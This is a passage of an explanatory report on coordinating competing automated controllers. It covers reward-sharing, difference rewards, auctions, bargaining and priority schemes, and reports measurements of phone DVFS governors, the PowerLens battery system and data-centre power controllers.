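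Two teams at a phone company could be in the same position if the battery team expects the owner to travel this weekend and the store team expects the owner to stay home. Both might welcome a controller that favours whichever team turns out to be right, but the owner has less reason to. In the cake example, the bet produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, while cutting the cake in half produces 40. Alice and Bob like the bet only because each expects to win. A maker that cares about the total should find out which team predicts better and give both teams the same forecast.

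### Adding user value to each agent's reward

A maker that keeps both agents can mix user value into their rewards, so that agent i maximises

rᵢ = (1 − s)·uᵢ + s·U,

where s is the share that user value has in the reward. If the limits are Light, the promotion agent gets 3(1 − s) + 10s = 3 + 7s from Modest. It gets 5 from Heavy whatever s is, because its own payoff and user value are both 5 there. Modest is therefore better once s exceeds 2/7. If the limits are Strict, it is better once s exceeds 1/5. The battery controller does better with Light above 1/5 if promotion is Modest, and above 1/4 if promotion is Heavy. With a share above 2/7, or about 29 percent, Modest and Light are best for both agents whatever the other does.

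Smaller shares give a mixture of results:

| Share of user value, s | Where the agents end up | User value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | Heavy and Strict | 2 |
| Between 1/5 and 1/4 | No stable pair of actions | Changes between 10, 5, 2 and 6 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/7 | Heavy and Light | 5 |
| Above 2/7 | Modest and Light | 10 |

With a share of 0.22, the agents keep cycling through the same settings. Starting from Modest and Light, the promotion agent gains by switching to Heavy, and the battery controller then gains by switching to Strict. The promotion agent then returns to Modest, and the battery controller returns to Light. A maker that raised the share cautiously from zero could see the phone become erratic before it improved, and might conclude that the idea was a mistake.

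The threshold of 2/7, like the weights, depends on the units. If the maker measured user value from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 10, the share would have to exceed 4/5.

Blending can also make a good outcome stable without leading the agents to it. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game, if user value had more than two thirds of the weight and the bonus for lower quality had the rest, two agents at the top quality of 7 would stay there, but two agents at 0 would still have no reason to move.

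### Paying an agent for the difference it makes

With s = 1, user value is every agent's entire reward. User value is then also the game's potential, so any change that benefits an agent benefits the user equally. This may be the right choice with two agents, but with many it makes learning slow. Suppose each of 100 agents makes a choice that adds or subtracts 1 from user value. One agent's choice changes the total by 2, while the other 99, if they are still trying things at random, typically move it by about 10. An agent that tries a good action will therefore often see user value fall. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert describe this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio that worsens as the system grows.

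Their remedy is the *difference reward*. It compares user value with what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action while every other agent did the same as before:

Dᵢ = U(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − U(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the agent's action, cᵢ is its default and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. When the agents' effects add up, as in the example with 100 agents, the others' contributions cancel and only the agent's own effect remains.

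This table shows the rewards in the battery and promotion game with Modest and Light as the defaults. Each cell gives the promotion agent's reward, then the battery controller's.

| | Light limits | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest promotion** | 10 − 10 = 0; 10 − 10 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0; 6 − 10 = −4 |
| **Heavy promotion** | 5 − 10 = −5; 5 − 5 = 0 | 2 − 6 = −4; 2 − 5 = −3 |

The promotion agent gets 0 from Modest and either −5 or −4 from Heavy. The battery controller gets 0 from Light and either −4 or −3 from Strict. Modest and Light are therefore dominant strategies, and when the agents choose them, user value is 10.

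The maker can choose the defaults without knowing the right answer. With Heavy and Strict as defaults, the promotion agent would get 5 or 4 from Modest and 0 from Heavy, so its actions would rank in the same order. Tumer and Wolpert prove that this holds for any fixed default, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Changing that action therefore alters the agent's reward by exactly as much as it alters user value.

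That guarantee covers only changes by one agent at a time. Suppose the pair Modest and Strict and the pair Heavy and Light were each worth only 1 to the owner. If the agents started at Heavy and Strict, which is worth 2, either one would lower user value by changing alone. Both would therefore stay put, even though changing together to Modest and Light would bring 10.

Tumer and Wolpert tested the idea in a simulation where a system had to choose a subset of 100 inaccurate measuring devices whose errors cancelled out. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps, agents learned badly when they all received the same overall score. They did best with a variant that compares an agent's action with the average over its possible actions instead of with one default. With 1,000 devices, this variant did up to twenty times better than a simple search that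 kept the best subset found so far, and it was the only method that made real use of the extra devices. A fixed default was easier to compute but lost some of the benefit.

#### Estimating what would have happened

The second term of the difference reward describes something that did not happen. For example, a phone that sent a promotional notification last night has no record of what would have happened without it. The phone's maker can replay the night without the notification in a good enough simulator, or train a model to estimate the missing result.

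*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares these two approaches. Eight simulated agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads at random across a grid. The simulator can rerun any moment with the same random events but without one agent's contribution, which gives that agent's exact difference reward for the step. The score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better. It was 26.6 percent when all agents received the same reward and 20.9 percent with exact difference rewards, which scored better in all eight paired runs. Exact difference rewards also beat a local reward for treating cells next to the fire in all eight, which suggests that giving agents individual feedback isn't enough if it measures the wrong thing.

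The learned estimates were much less useful. Moghaddasi trained a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the team's result for each action an agent could take, and used its predictions to calculate each agent's credit. Agents trained this way did no better than those trained with the shared reward. Four critics predicted the team's results well, accounting for about 90 percent of the variation, but their estimates of the credit for individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. At each moment, a critic learns only from the action the agent took. Random changes in the fire also affect the result far more than any one agent's choice, so a critic can predict the result well without learning what a single agent contributed.

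This is one simulated task, and a phone's agents may be easier or harder to tell apart. But a phone maker might well rely on the test that the critics passed. A model that accurately predicts owners' satisfaction could still be badly wrong about how much of it came from the battery controller. A safer way to estimate the missing result is to have an agent take its default action on a random sample of phones and compare the owners' responses.

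Exact removal can also give misleading rewards if the rest of the system wasn't trained for it. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team of agents that each examine one region of a medical image and pass their findings to another agent, which writes the report. Training with difference rewards, computed by deleting one agent's findings, produced slightly worse reports than training with a shared reward. The writing agent hadn't been trained with findings missing, so the measured difference partly reflected how well it handled their absence.

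For a phone, this is a reason to use an ordinary setting as the default for comparison. No owner has a phone with background limits switched off, so comparing against that state would be of little use for understanding normal use. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes drawing the default at random from the agent's own past actions, which keeps the comparison close to situations the system has already encountered.

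### Charges and auctions

A maker can leave the agents' objectives unchanged and penalize harmful actions. The penalty is a number that the maker subtracts from the agent's reward or from a budget that an arbiter keeps.

If the limits are Light, the promotion agent earns 2 more from Heavy than from Modest, so a charge above 2 for Heavy makes Modest its best action. The battery controller always earns 1 more from Strict than from Light, so a charge above 1 for Strict makes Light its best action. With both charges, the agents choose Modest and Light. Using only one charge does no better than repairing only one agent. User value is 6 if the maker charges only for Heavy and 5 if it charges only for Strict. The right charge for one agent can also depend on the other agent's action. A charge of 1.5 is enough to stop Heavy promotion while the limits are Strict, but promotion becomes Heavy again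 once the limits return to Light.

Economists usually set such a charge equal to the harm done. Heavy promotion lowers the battery controller's payoff by 3 whatever the limits are, and Strict limits lower the promotion agent's payoff by 3 or 4, so charges of that size would work here. But they reflect only harm to the other agent, and a charge based on harm to the owner would need an estimate of user value, as the difference reward does. A charge that is too high does no harm in this game, but on a real phone it might suppress a notification about something the owner has been waiting to buy.

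The maker may not know another company's objective well enough to calculate a charge. Li (2020), in *Coordination and Communication of Autonomous Subsystems in Cyber Physical Systems*, considers a centre that can observe each subsystem's behaviour but not its objective. The centre sets prices and gradually infers the objectives from the subsystems' responses. In our game, it could raise the charge for Heavy promotion until promotion fell to Modest. The amount to learn grows quickly in larger systems. If each subsystem's state consists of d numbers and its objective is quadratic, Li shows that N subsystems have to reveal at least 2Nd² numbers through their behaviour. Ten subsystems with three numbers each would have to reveal at least 180. Li also assumes that the subsystems don't directly affect each other's states, which is rarely true of components that share a battery.

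In an auction, the agents' bids set the price. In a *Vickrey auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent therefore does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. Bidding less can only make the agent miss an item it would have gained from, and bidding more can only make it overpay.

Suppose the maker auctions the right to choose both settings. The promotion agent would pick Heavy and Light for a payoff of 5, and the battery controller would pick Modest and Strict for a payoff of 4. Either would get 0 if it lost, so they bid 5 and 4. The promotion agent wins and pays 4. User value is 5, which is higher than in the equilibrium without an auction. But honest bids measure how much each agent gains from control, and the agent that gains most may not be the best one for the owner.

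Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, design an auction in which honest bidding does serve the overall goal. At each step, the agents bid for the right to act. The winner changes the state of the world and in effect sells the new state to whichever agent wins the next auction. Its utility is

r + γ·(highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now),

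where r is the immediate reward from the environment and γ discounts later rewards. An agent whose action earns nothing today can therefore still profit, if it makes the next step more valuable to others.

But the payments do not balance. The earlier winner receives the next winner's full bid, while the next winner pays only the second-highest bid. The next winner can therefore bid far too much without paying more, which inflates the earlier agent's reward. Chang and colleagues prevent this by giving every agent a clone that can do the same thing. When the winning agent and its clone bid the same amount, the second-highest bid equals the highest, so the winner pays what it bid.

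This arrangement, called a *cloned Vickrey society*, provably has an equilibrium in which every agent bids the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. In that equilibrium, the highest bidder is always the right agent to act, so self-interested agents together maximise the overall reward.

The theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria. Suppose an action is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Clones make such overbidding riskier because a copy may bid nearly as much, and the winner would then have to pay that amount. In one simulation, a reward of 0.8 lay at the end of a chain of six states. The societies without clones failed to learn the best route, while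 the best version with clones learned it fastest.

The setting is much narrower than a phone's, because only one agent acts at a time and all the money originally comes from one overall reward. On a phone, Adaptive Battery and the store's recommender act simultaneously, and no log contains the user value that would fund their payments. Running two copies of every agent would also use more power, which works against the purpose of a battery controller.

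### Priorities and limits

With a fixed order of priority, the arbiter doesn't need to weigh one measure against another. It satisfies the first measure as fully as possible and uses the second only to break ties. With battery life first, it picks Modest and Strict, which give the highest battery payoff, 4, and a user value of 6. With promotion first, it picks Heavy and Light, which give a user value of 5. The game has no ties for the highest payoff, so the second measure never affects the choice. The same would be true of most decisions in which the first measure is a precise number. A strict order makes more sense for rare overrides, such as the owner's manual settings.

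Setting a limit is less extreme. The arbiter maximises the promotion payoff but requires the battery payoff to be at least b. It picks Modest and Light when b is above 0 and at most 3. A limit of 0 or lower allows Heavy and Light, and if b is between 3 and 4, only Modest and Strict qualifies. DeepMind's recommender for the app store has the same structure.

Limits are easier to set than weights because each stays in its own units. An engineer can require a full day of charge for most owners without deciding how many installs an hour of battery life is worth. But a limit treats all permitted outcomes as equally good. If an agent had more levels of promotion to choose from, it would keep increasing promotion until it reached the limit, even if the last few notifications brought hardly any installs and used a lot of charge. Limits can also contradict each other. No outcome gives promotion at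 least 4 and the battery at least 1, so a maker that required both would still need a priority rule.

In a federation, separate agents act under common rules, and those rules have to limit every agent that matters. If the rules banned only Heavy promotion, the battery controller would stay Strict.

### Letting the agents bargain

*Nash bargaining* starts from what each agent gets if they fail to agree and chooses the outcome that maximises the product of their gains:

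(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

The disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂ are both 1 if the agents would otherwise remain at the bad equilibrium. Modest and Light gives (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4. Heavy and Light would leave the battery controller below 1, and Modest and Strict would leave the promotion agent below 1, so neither outcome can be a bargain. The agents would choose Modest and Light even if they could mix outcomes at random.

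Bargaining has an advantage over a weighted sum because the units of the payoffs don't affect the choice. Multiplying every battery payoff by 10, including the disagreement payoff, multiplies every product by 10, so the same option wins. *Guaranteed Cost Structured Control in Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games* (Roy and Tallapragada, 2026) suggests using the Nash solution to choose the weights for a joint controller when there are two parties. Researchers have also tested it on the controllers of mobile networks.

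But the formula leaves out user value. If Modest and Light were worth 1 to the owner and the other user values stayed the same, the agents would still choose it, and the owner would be worse off than at the equilibrium, which is worth 2. A bargain that included the owner as a third party would rule out that outcome. It might instead alternate between Heavy and Light on one day and Modest and Strict on the next, giving average payoffs of 2.5 to the promotion agent, 2 to the battery controller and 5.5 to the owner.

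The result also depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the agents fail to agree. If the fallback were Heavy and Light, the promotion agent would already get 5, its maximum, and would have nothing to bargain for. Whoever sets the fallback therefore has much of the power over the agreement.

### Can competing controllers beat every weighting?

Some control engineers set up a competition on purpose. Kricheli's (2022) master's thesis, *Differential Games for Compositional Handling of Competing Control Tasks*, divides the control of one machine among imaginary players, each with its own objective, and the machine follows the equilibrium of their game. Kricheli also states, citing earlier work, that no weighting of the objectives would give the same solution as such a game. If competition could reach good solutions that a central controller can't, that would be a strong argument for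 leaving a phone's agents in conflict.

The battery and promotion game ends in Heavy and Strict, which no weighting yields because both agents would prefer Modest and Light. This is a general problem for the claim. Critch and Russell prove that, if an agent may choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. An equilibrium that no weighting yields is therefore not Pareto-optimal, so some other policy would improve at least one objective without harming any. *Output Feedback Guaranteed Cost Equilibrium in Networked Multi-Agent Linear-Quadratic Difference Games* (2026) makes a related point for a family of control games. Whatever positive weights one chooses, the weighted cost at the equilibrium is at least as high as the lowest that joint control could achieve.

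Random choice matters to this argument. Suppose a phone has three settings, with payoffs on two measures of 5 and 0, 0 and 5, and 2 and 2. The compromise of 2 and 2 is Pareto-optimal among the three, but no weighting selects it, because any weighted average gives the compromise 2 and at least one of the extremes 2.5 or more. Switching at random between the extremes would average 2.5 on each measure, which is also more than the compromise gives. An owner might still prefer a phone that behaves the same way every day. The compromise could then be better for the owner even though weights can't select it, but setting a minimum for each measure would find it without any competition between agents.

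The claim also isn't true of every game. *Nash equilibria strategies and equivalent single-objective optimization problems* (2019) shows that, in some linear differential games, the equilibrium also solves a single-objective problem in which all the controllers cooperate.

Kricheli's own experiment compares the game with an ordinary controller that uses one weighting, the average of the two objectives. The task is to move a cart to a target position while bringing a pendulum mounted on it to a target angle. With the lightest cart, both methods took 3 seconds to settle in the first simulation, while in the second the ordinary controller took 12.5 seconds and the game took 16. The game was faster in the other eight comparisons. With the heaviest cart, the game took 3 seconds and the ordinary controller 8 in the first simulation, and 16 and 45 seconds respectively in the second.

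Those differences probably come from what each objective penalises rather than from competition. The ordinary controller's objective penalises the force and torque it applies, while the players' objectives penalise "virtual inputs", which in this system are accelerations. A heavier cart needs more force for the same acceleration, so the ordinary controller's penalty for quick movement rises with the cart's weight, and the players' penalties stay about the same. This would explain why the game's times did not change at all with the cart's weight. An ordinary controller with a lower penalty on force might have been just as fast, but the thesis doesn't test one.

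The remaining argument is convenience: an engineer may find it easier to tune one objective at a time than to weigh everything at once. Kricheli demonstrates this on a simulated drone whose speed objective changes as it approaches a wall, but acknowledges that no general conditions guarantee that the equations for such an equilibrium have a solution, or only one. On this evidence, a phone maker has no reason to expect competing agents to find something better for the owner. Their equilibrium may well differ from every weighted optimum, but it is usually worse by the agents' own measures.

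### One controller or a federation

The best argument for a single controller is that the important information lies in how components affect one another. Saxena, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On a Foundation Model for Operating Systems*, propose training one large model on a whole operating system's logs, hardware measurements and application demands. Their example is the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, and the cache, which decides which data to keep in fast memory. How long a program takes depends partly on what is in the cache, so a scheduler tuned alone learns from running times that shift as the cache changes. A joint model could learn this connection directly. It would also have no separate agents that could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, and the maker would have only one objective to inspect.

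Saxena and colleagues present a research agenda without experiments, and they describe three obstacles. Some decisions come every few nanoseconds, which is too fast for a large model. People might struggle to understand why the model acted as it did. And if engineers tuned the model separately for each task, the resulting parts could still make decisions that combine badly, which is the original problem. Saxena and colleagues suggest tuning the parts together, or proving guarantees for each part that also hold when the parts are combined.

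The best argument for a federation is that no single component can have all the information, and on a phone much of it belongs to other companies. Li gives this as a reason to use prices, since a centre can't calculate the best action for a subsystem whose objective is secret but can still influence what it does. Roy and Tallapragada show that partial information is a problem even when everyone cooperates. In their example, two controllers share a system with two changing quantities, and each can observe only one of them. Whatever the weights on the two objectives, the ideal joint control required a controller to respond to something it could not observe. Roy and Tallapragada therefore look for controls that use only the information each controller has and keep the total weighted cost below a chosen bound.

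Separate agents may also adapt faster than a single learner. Chang and colleagues trained their society of bidding agents, and a single learner with the same set of skills, to reach a green goal in two simulated rooms. When they moved the reward to a blue goal, the society relearned the task much faster and changed less of what it had already learned. A phone maker that replaces one component a year would value this, though the task was far simpler than running a phone.

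The dispute is partly about user value, which both designs need to estimate and neither can supply. A central controller needs that estimate, or good weights in its place. Difference rewards and charges that reflect harm to the owner also depend on it. If the maker's estimate is wrong, both designs will pursue the wrong goal, and the central controller may do so more effectively.

If the estimate is reasonable, the practical choice for a phone is probably to combine central and local control. A slow central component can use data about the whole phone to set limits, charges or reward shares, and fast local agents can act within them. Saxena and colleagues suggest a similar approach until large models become faster: one could choose among existing policies over longer periods and let the chosen policy make each immediate decision. The central component would have to adjust related agents together,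 since correcting only one recovers just part of the loss.

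## Measurements and simulations: power controllers in phones and servers

Power controllers are easier to experiment on than an app store. An engineer can fix one governor's setting, let another run freely and read the result off a power meter, which shows what caused a slowdown and by what steps. Zhang, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance*, did this on Google's Pixel 7 and Pixel 7 Pro while the phones ran small language models. (DVFS, or dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, means changing a chip's speed and voltage to save power.)

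### The downward spiral on a Pixel phone

These phones run most of a language model's calculations on the graphics chip (GPU). The main processor (CPU) has to keep sending the GPU tasks, because the GPU can hold only two waiting tasks. Both chips also use the phone's memory. The CPU, the GPU and the memory each have their own governor, which is a set of hand-written rules.

The GPU's governor uses a manufacturer's table that gives, for each frequency, a target range for *utilisation*, the share of time the chip is busy. The governor steps the frequency down when utilisation falls below the range and up when it rises above. The CPU's governor estimates the current load from recent activity and picks the lowest frequency that should handle it. That estimate keeps falling while a task waits for another component. The memory governor jumps to its top frequency when traffic is heavy and steps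 down as traffic eases, updating its choice every 20 milliseconds.

These rules make sense for a chip that has little to do, since it can run slower and still finish in time. But a chip can also be idle because it is waiting for another chip, and utilisation looks the same in both cases. This is how the CPU and GPU governors end up slowing each other down:

1. The CPU is idle much of the time, so its governor lowers its frequency.
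2. The slower CPU takes longer to send each task, so the GPU waits more and its utilisation falls.
3. The GPU's governor responds by lowering the GPU's frequency.
4. The slower GPU takes longer over each task, so the CPU waits more, its utilisation falls, and its governor lowers its frequency again.

Zhang and colleagues recorded this on a phone. They held the GPU at its top frequency for a quarter of a second, then let its governor take over:

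| Time (ms) | Event |
|---|---|
| 250 | The researchers release the GPU, which is running at 848 MHz |
| 338 | The GPU is down to 510 MHz, with the CPU steady at 1,277 MHz |
| 363 | The CPU drops to 1,106 MHz |
| 399 | The GPU drops to 471 MHz |
| 821 | The GPU reaches its minimum, 151 MHz |
| 935 | The CPU reaches its minimum, 500 MHz |

The fall took less than 0.7 seconds. It also happens when the CPU is released instead. In a second recording, in the appendix to *Rethinking DVFS for Mobile LLMs*, both chips reached their minimum within about a third of a second.

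The researchers also tested each direction separately, because a recording of two falling lines would not prove that each decline caused the other. When they lowered the CPU's fixed frequency from 2,850 to 500 MHz, the GPU's average utilisation fell from 70.9 to 52.9 percent. When they lowered the GPU's frequency from 848 to 151 MHz, the CPU's utilisation fell from 25.7 to 7.9 percent.

This conflict is indirect because neither governor gains when the other does badly, unlike in the notification-timing game. The phone gets slower even though each governor follows a reasonable rule.

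### How much of the loss comes from the interaction

The CPU can run at 18 frequencies, the GPU at 12 and the memory at 13, which makes 2,808 combinations. Zhang and colleagues tried them all with a prompt and an answer of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They bypassed the phones' batteries, turned off the screens and measured the power every 0.2 milliseconds. They then looked for the fastest combination that used no more energy than the phone's own governors.

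For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the best settings cut the wait for the first token by 40.4 percent and the time for each later token by 31.8 percent. For the larger StableLM, the cuts were 23.0 and 37.1 percent. The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 40.4% longer" latency under the governors, but if the best settings take 40.4 percent less time, the governors take about 68 percent longer. At equal speed, the best settings would have saved 5.0 to 16.6 percent of the energy.

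To find out how much each governor contributed, the researchers let one run while they fixed the frequencies of the other two components. This table shows how much time the best fixed frequency would have saved at about the same energy:

| Governor running alone | Each later token | First token |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 41.0% (TinyLlama), 34.6% (StableLM) | 11.2% (TinyLlama) |
| CPU | 13.2% (TinyLlama), 13.4% (StableLM) | 18.9% (TinyLlama), 16.2% (StableLM) |
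| Memory | 4.8% (TinyLlama) | Close to the best |

So the GPU's governor runs the chip much too slowly even when the CPU's frequency is fixed at a moderate level. While the phone writes an answer, the GPU is busy only about 70 percent of the time even with the CPU at full speed, which is below the governor's target range. Much of the speed would therefore still be lost even if the two governors never affected each other.

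The paper doesn't separately report the time lost to the spiral, and it can't be calculated by subtracting the losses the paper does report. For TinyLlama's later tokens, the loss is 41.0 percent from the GPU's governor alone but only 31.8 percent from all three governors together. The combined loss can be smaller because each comparison allows a different amount of energy. To isolate the interaction, the researchers would need four runs on the same prompts: one with neither of the two interacting governors active, one with each alone and one with both.

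The times suggest that the interaction may add little delay on average. StableLM took 495.0 milliseconds per token with only the GPU's governor active, and 492.5 with all three governors active on a different set of prompts. For TinyLlama, the times were 215.1 and 210.7. The different prompts make this a rough comparison, but it fits the paper's other finding that the CPU's frequency had little effect on the GPU's governor unless it was very low. The experiments leave little doubt that the spiral happens, but it is much less clear how much delay it adds in ordinary use.

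### FUSE, a single governor for both chips

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement called FUSE, which chooses the CPU and GPU frequencies together. When someone installs a language model, FUSE tests GPU frequencies from the highest down until energy use fits a budget, then does the same for the CPU. It leaves memory to the existing governor, which was already close to the best. The search needs about seven or eight test runs for each prompt length instead of 2,808, and takes between 18 and 79 minutes per model. FUSE then applies the stored frequencies whenever the model runs.

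The researchers tested three models on 200 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. With the same energy budget, FUSE cut the average wait for the first token by 7.0 to 16.9 percent and the time per later token by 25.4 to 36.8 percent. TinyLlama's complete answers took 19.6 seconds instead of 25.2. *Rethinking DVFS for Mobile LLMs* (Zhang, Dash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, renames the system CORE and reports slightly larger reductions of 8.5 to 17.7 percent and 27.8 to 39.6 percent, respectively. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues also report energy savings of 6.3 to 15.8 percent for the same three models when speed is the target.

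Those gains don't come from coordination alone, because FUSE also corrects each governor's own tendency to run too slowly. A maker could perhaps get much of the benefit by giving the GPU's governor a better table. FUSE also relies on the device running one predictable task. Its stored frequencies may suit a language model running by itself with the screen off, but they could be wrong if the owner is playing a game at the same time.

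*SparseDVFS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots. In its measurements, the CPU and GPU frequencies often moved in opposite directions while the computer ran an image-recognition model under its standard hand-written governors. While the GPU was busy, the CPU had little to do, so its governor slowed it down. When the GPU finished and needed more data, the CPU was still slow, and the GPU had to wait for it to speed up.

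SparseDVFS sets the CPU, GPU and memory frequencies together before each block of work begins. It runs the CPU fast while preparing work for the GPU, then lets the CPU slow down. The system used 78.17 percent less energy on average than the standard governors, but part of that saving came from matching the frequencies to each type of calculation. Running every component at its maximum frequency saved 46.86 percent, mostly because the work finished sooner. The standard governors were therefore a weak baseline that an engineer could have beaten without any coordination.

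### PowerLens and the owner's corrections

None of these tests involved a person waiting for an answer. PowerLens, the research system from Feng and colleagues, comes closer to measuring what owners think. It chooses 18 settings jointly, including screen brightness, location accuracy, background limits and the CPU governor.

PowerLens divides each decision among four agents. The first works out what the owner is doing from the contents of the screen, the second proposes settings, and the third checks and applies them. These three use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The fourth is a hand-written routine that detects when the owner has changed a setting. All four share the goal of saving power without spoiling the owner's experience, so PowerLens provides evidence about dividing up a task but little about agents whose goals conflict.

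The owner's corrections are binding, so at the start of each decision, the fourth agent compares the phone's settings with the ones PowerLens left. If the owner has turned the brightness up, PowerLens must leave it there for the rest of that session in the app. Repeated corrections also become lasting preferences. The first correction creates a possible rule with a confidence of 0.5. If the owner makes the same correction the next day, the confidence rises to 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.2 = 0.665. A third correction the day after raises it to 0.818, which passes the threshold of 0.8, so PowerLens adopts the rule.

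But PowerLens also has a second kind of binding rule. When the battery is under 10 percent, it must keep brightness at or below 512, on a scale up to 4,096. If the owner raises brightness above 512 at 5 percent battery, the two rules conflict, and Feng and colleagues don't explain which one takes precedence.

They tested PowerLens on 48 tasks in common apps. In the table, "accuracy" is how closely the settings matched what the owner was supposed to prefer, and the energy savings are relative to ordinary Android:

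| System | Energy saved | Accuracy | Safety violations | Experience score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android's Battery Saver | 4.6% | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.6 |
| Fixed rules for each type of app | 19.9% | 63.5% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| One language-model agent | 48.4% | 52.1% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| PowerLens | 38.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% | 4.3 |

The single agent saved the most energy, partly by turning off location services and setting the screen to minimum brightness. But it also lacked PowerLens's preference memory and safety checks, so this isn't a fair test of one agent against four.

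The researchers calculated the experience scores in the table from the preferred settings of five imaginary users, which another language model, GPT-5.4, wrote. They also had ten people use PowerLens on their own phones for 14 days. The participants gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5, and nine were willing to keep using it. Eight thought their battery life had improved, and eight reported no significant interference with daily use. Participants reversed 25.7 percent of PowerLens's changes on the first day and 4.9 percent on the last. These results are encouraging, but all ten knew they were trying a battery-saving system, and nobody used a dummy version for comparison. The drop in reversals could also mean that some of them got used to settings they didn't like.

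Corrections reveal only problems that the owner can see and undo. An owner who dislikes a dim screen can brighten it at once, but one who gets a message late may never connect the delay with a background limit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such delayed or invisible effects. Many of Adaptive Battery's side effects would be of this kind.

PowerLens also takes 12.2 seconds to reach a decision, so it can't replace a governor that acts within milliseconds and can only choose which governor runs. It also requires special access to the phone's software and sends information about the owner's activity to a remote server. The researchers estimate that it uses 0.5 percent of the phone's battery a day, not counting the energy the server uses to run the language model.

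### Five power controllers in a data centre

FUSE and PowerLens both replace separate decisions with a joint one. An older study of data centres kept the separate controllers and changed how they communicate. Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues (2008), in *No “Power” Struggles*, considered a single controller for everything but thought it impractical, partly because different companies supplied the parts. They worked with five hand-written controllers of kinds already on sale:

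- An *efficiency controller* adjusts a server's processor frequency to keep utilisation near a target, normally 75 percent.
- A *server manager* slows the processor if the server exceeds its power budget.
- An *enclosure manager* divides a power budget among the servers in one cabinet.
- A *group manager* does the same for a larger group of servers and enclosures.
- A *virtual machine controller* moves programs onto fewer servers and turns off the empty ones.

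The first two can conflict directly, because both set the processor's frequency. Suppose a server is overheating and its manager slows the processor. Utilisation then rises above 75 percent, so the efficiency controller speeds the processor up again and cancels the correction.

The virtual machine controller can cause a slower spiral. If it packs too many programs onto a server, the server exceeds its power budget and the server manager slows it down. The slower server gets less work done, and the virtual machine controller can wrongly count this as spare capacity and move even more programs there.

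#### Acting through another controller's target

Raghavendra and colleagues' solution is to let only the efficiency controller set the frequency. The server manager changes that controller's utilisation target instead:

new target = old target + β × (power used − power budget),

where β determines how strongly the manager reacts.

Suppose a server uses 10 watts more than its budget, and β is half a percentage point per watt. The manager raises the target from 75 to 80 percent. The processor is still only 75 percent busy, so the efficiency controller slows it to 75/80, or about 94 percent, of its original frequency, where the same work keeps it 80 percent busy. Power use falls, and the efficiency controller doesn't reverse the change because the lower frequency meets its own target. If the server is still over budget, the manager raises the target again.

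The efficiency controller needs no information about why its target moved. It reacts as it would to a change in the amount of work, so engineers can analyse its stability with the usual methods. The server manager also acts only once for every five adjustments by the efficiency controller, which gives the faster controller time to settle. At higher levels, the enclosure and group managers likewise change the budgets of the controllers below them. The virtual machine controller needed more changes. It receives those budgets and reports of violations, and it corrects its utilisation readings for each processor's current speed.

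A phone's maker could try something similar with the governors on the Pixel. For example, the software that runs a language model could lower the GPU governor's utilisation target while the model generates an answer, so that the governor keeps the GPU at a higher frequency. But this only works if someone has already found that the target is the problem.

#### What coordination gained and cost

The researchers tested their design mostly in simulation, with records of real activity on 180 servers at nine companies. They modelled two kinds of machine, a low-power one called Blade A and a larger one called Server B:

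| System | Power saved | Performance lost | Violations of server budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade A, coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
| Blade A, uncoordinated | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Server B, coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Server B, uncoordinated | 63% | 19% | 1% |

(For the uncoordinated blades, the paper's text gives 7 percent violations instead of 8.)

On both machines, the uncoordinated controllers saved more power. Some of that saving came from doing less work, since the simulation discarded any work a server couldn't finish in time. On Server B, this explains the whole difference. With coordination, the server used 43 percent of the original power to do 94 percent of the work, and without it, the server used 37 percent to do 81 percent, so the power per unit of work was the same. On Blade A, the uncoordinated controllers still used about 14 percent less power per unit of work.

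On Server B, the uncoordinated controllers broke the server budgets less often than the coordinated ones, perhaps because they slowed the machines so much. Coordination mattered more with tighter budgets. When each server's limit was 20 percent below its maximum power, the uncoordinated blades had 28 percent violations and lost 13 percent of their performance, while the coordinated blades had 2 percent violations and lost 2 percent of their performance.

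Partial coordination could be worse than none. When the researchers kept the rest of the design but stopped giving the power budgets to the virtual machine controller, violations on Blade A rose to 23 percent, almost three times the figure with no coordination. That controller made the largest changes of the five, and without the budgets it put more load on servers than their budgets allowed.

The researchers also ran the efficiency controller and the server manager without coordination on a real server in their laboratory. Under sustained heavy load, the server overheated until its thermal protection activated. This was a simple prototype on one machine, and the paper reports no matching run with the coordinated design. The test still confirms that the conflict can cause overheating as well as waste electricity.

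### IBM's joint objective

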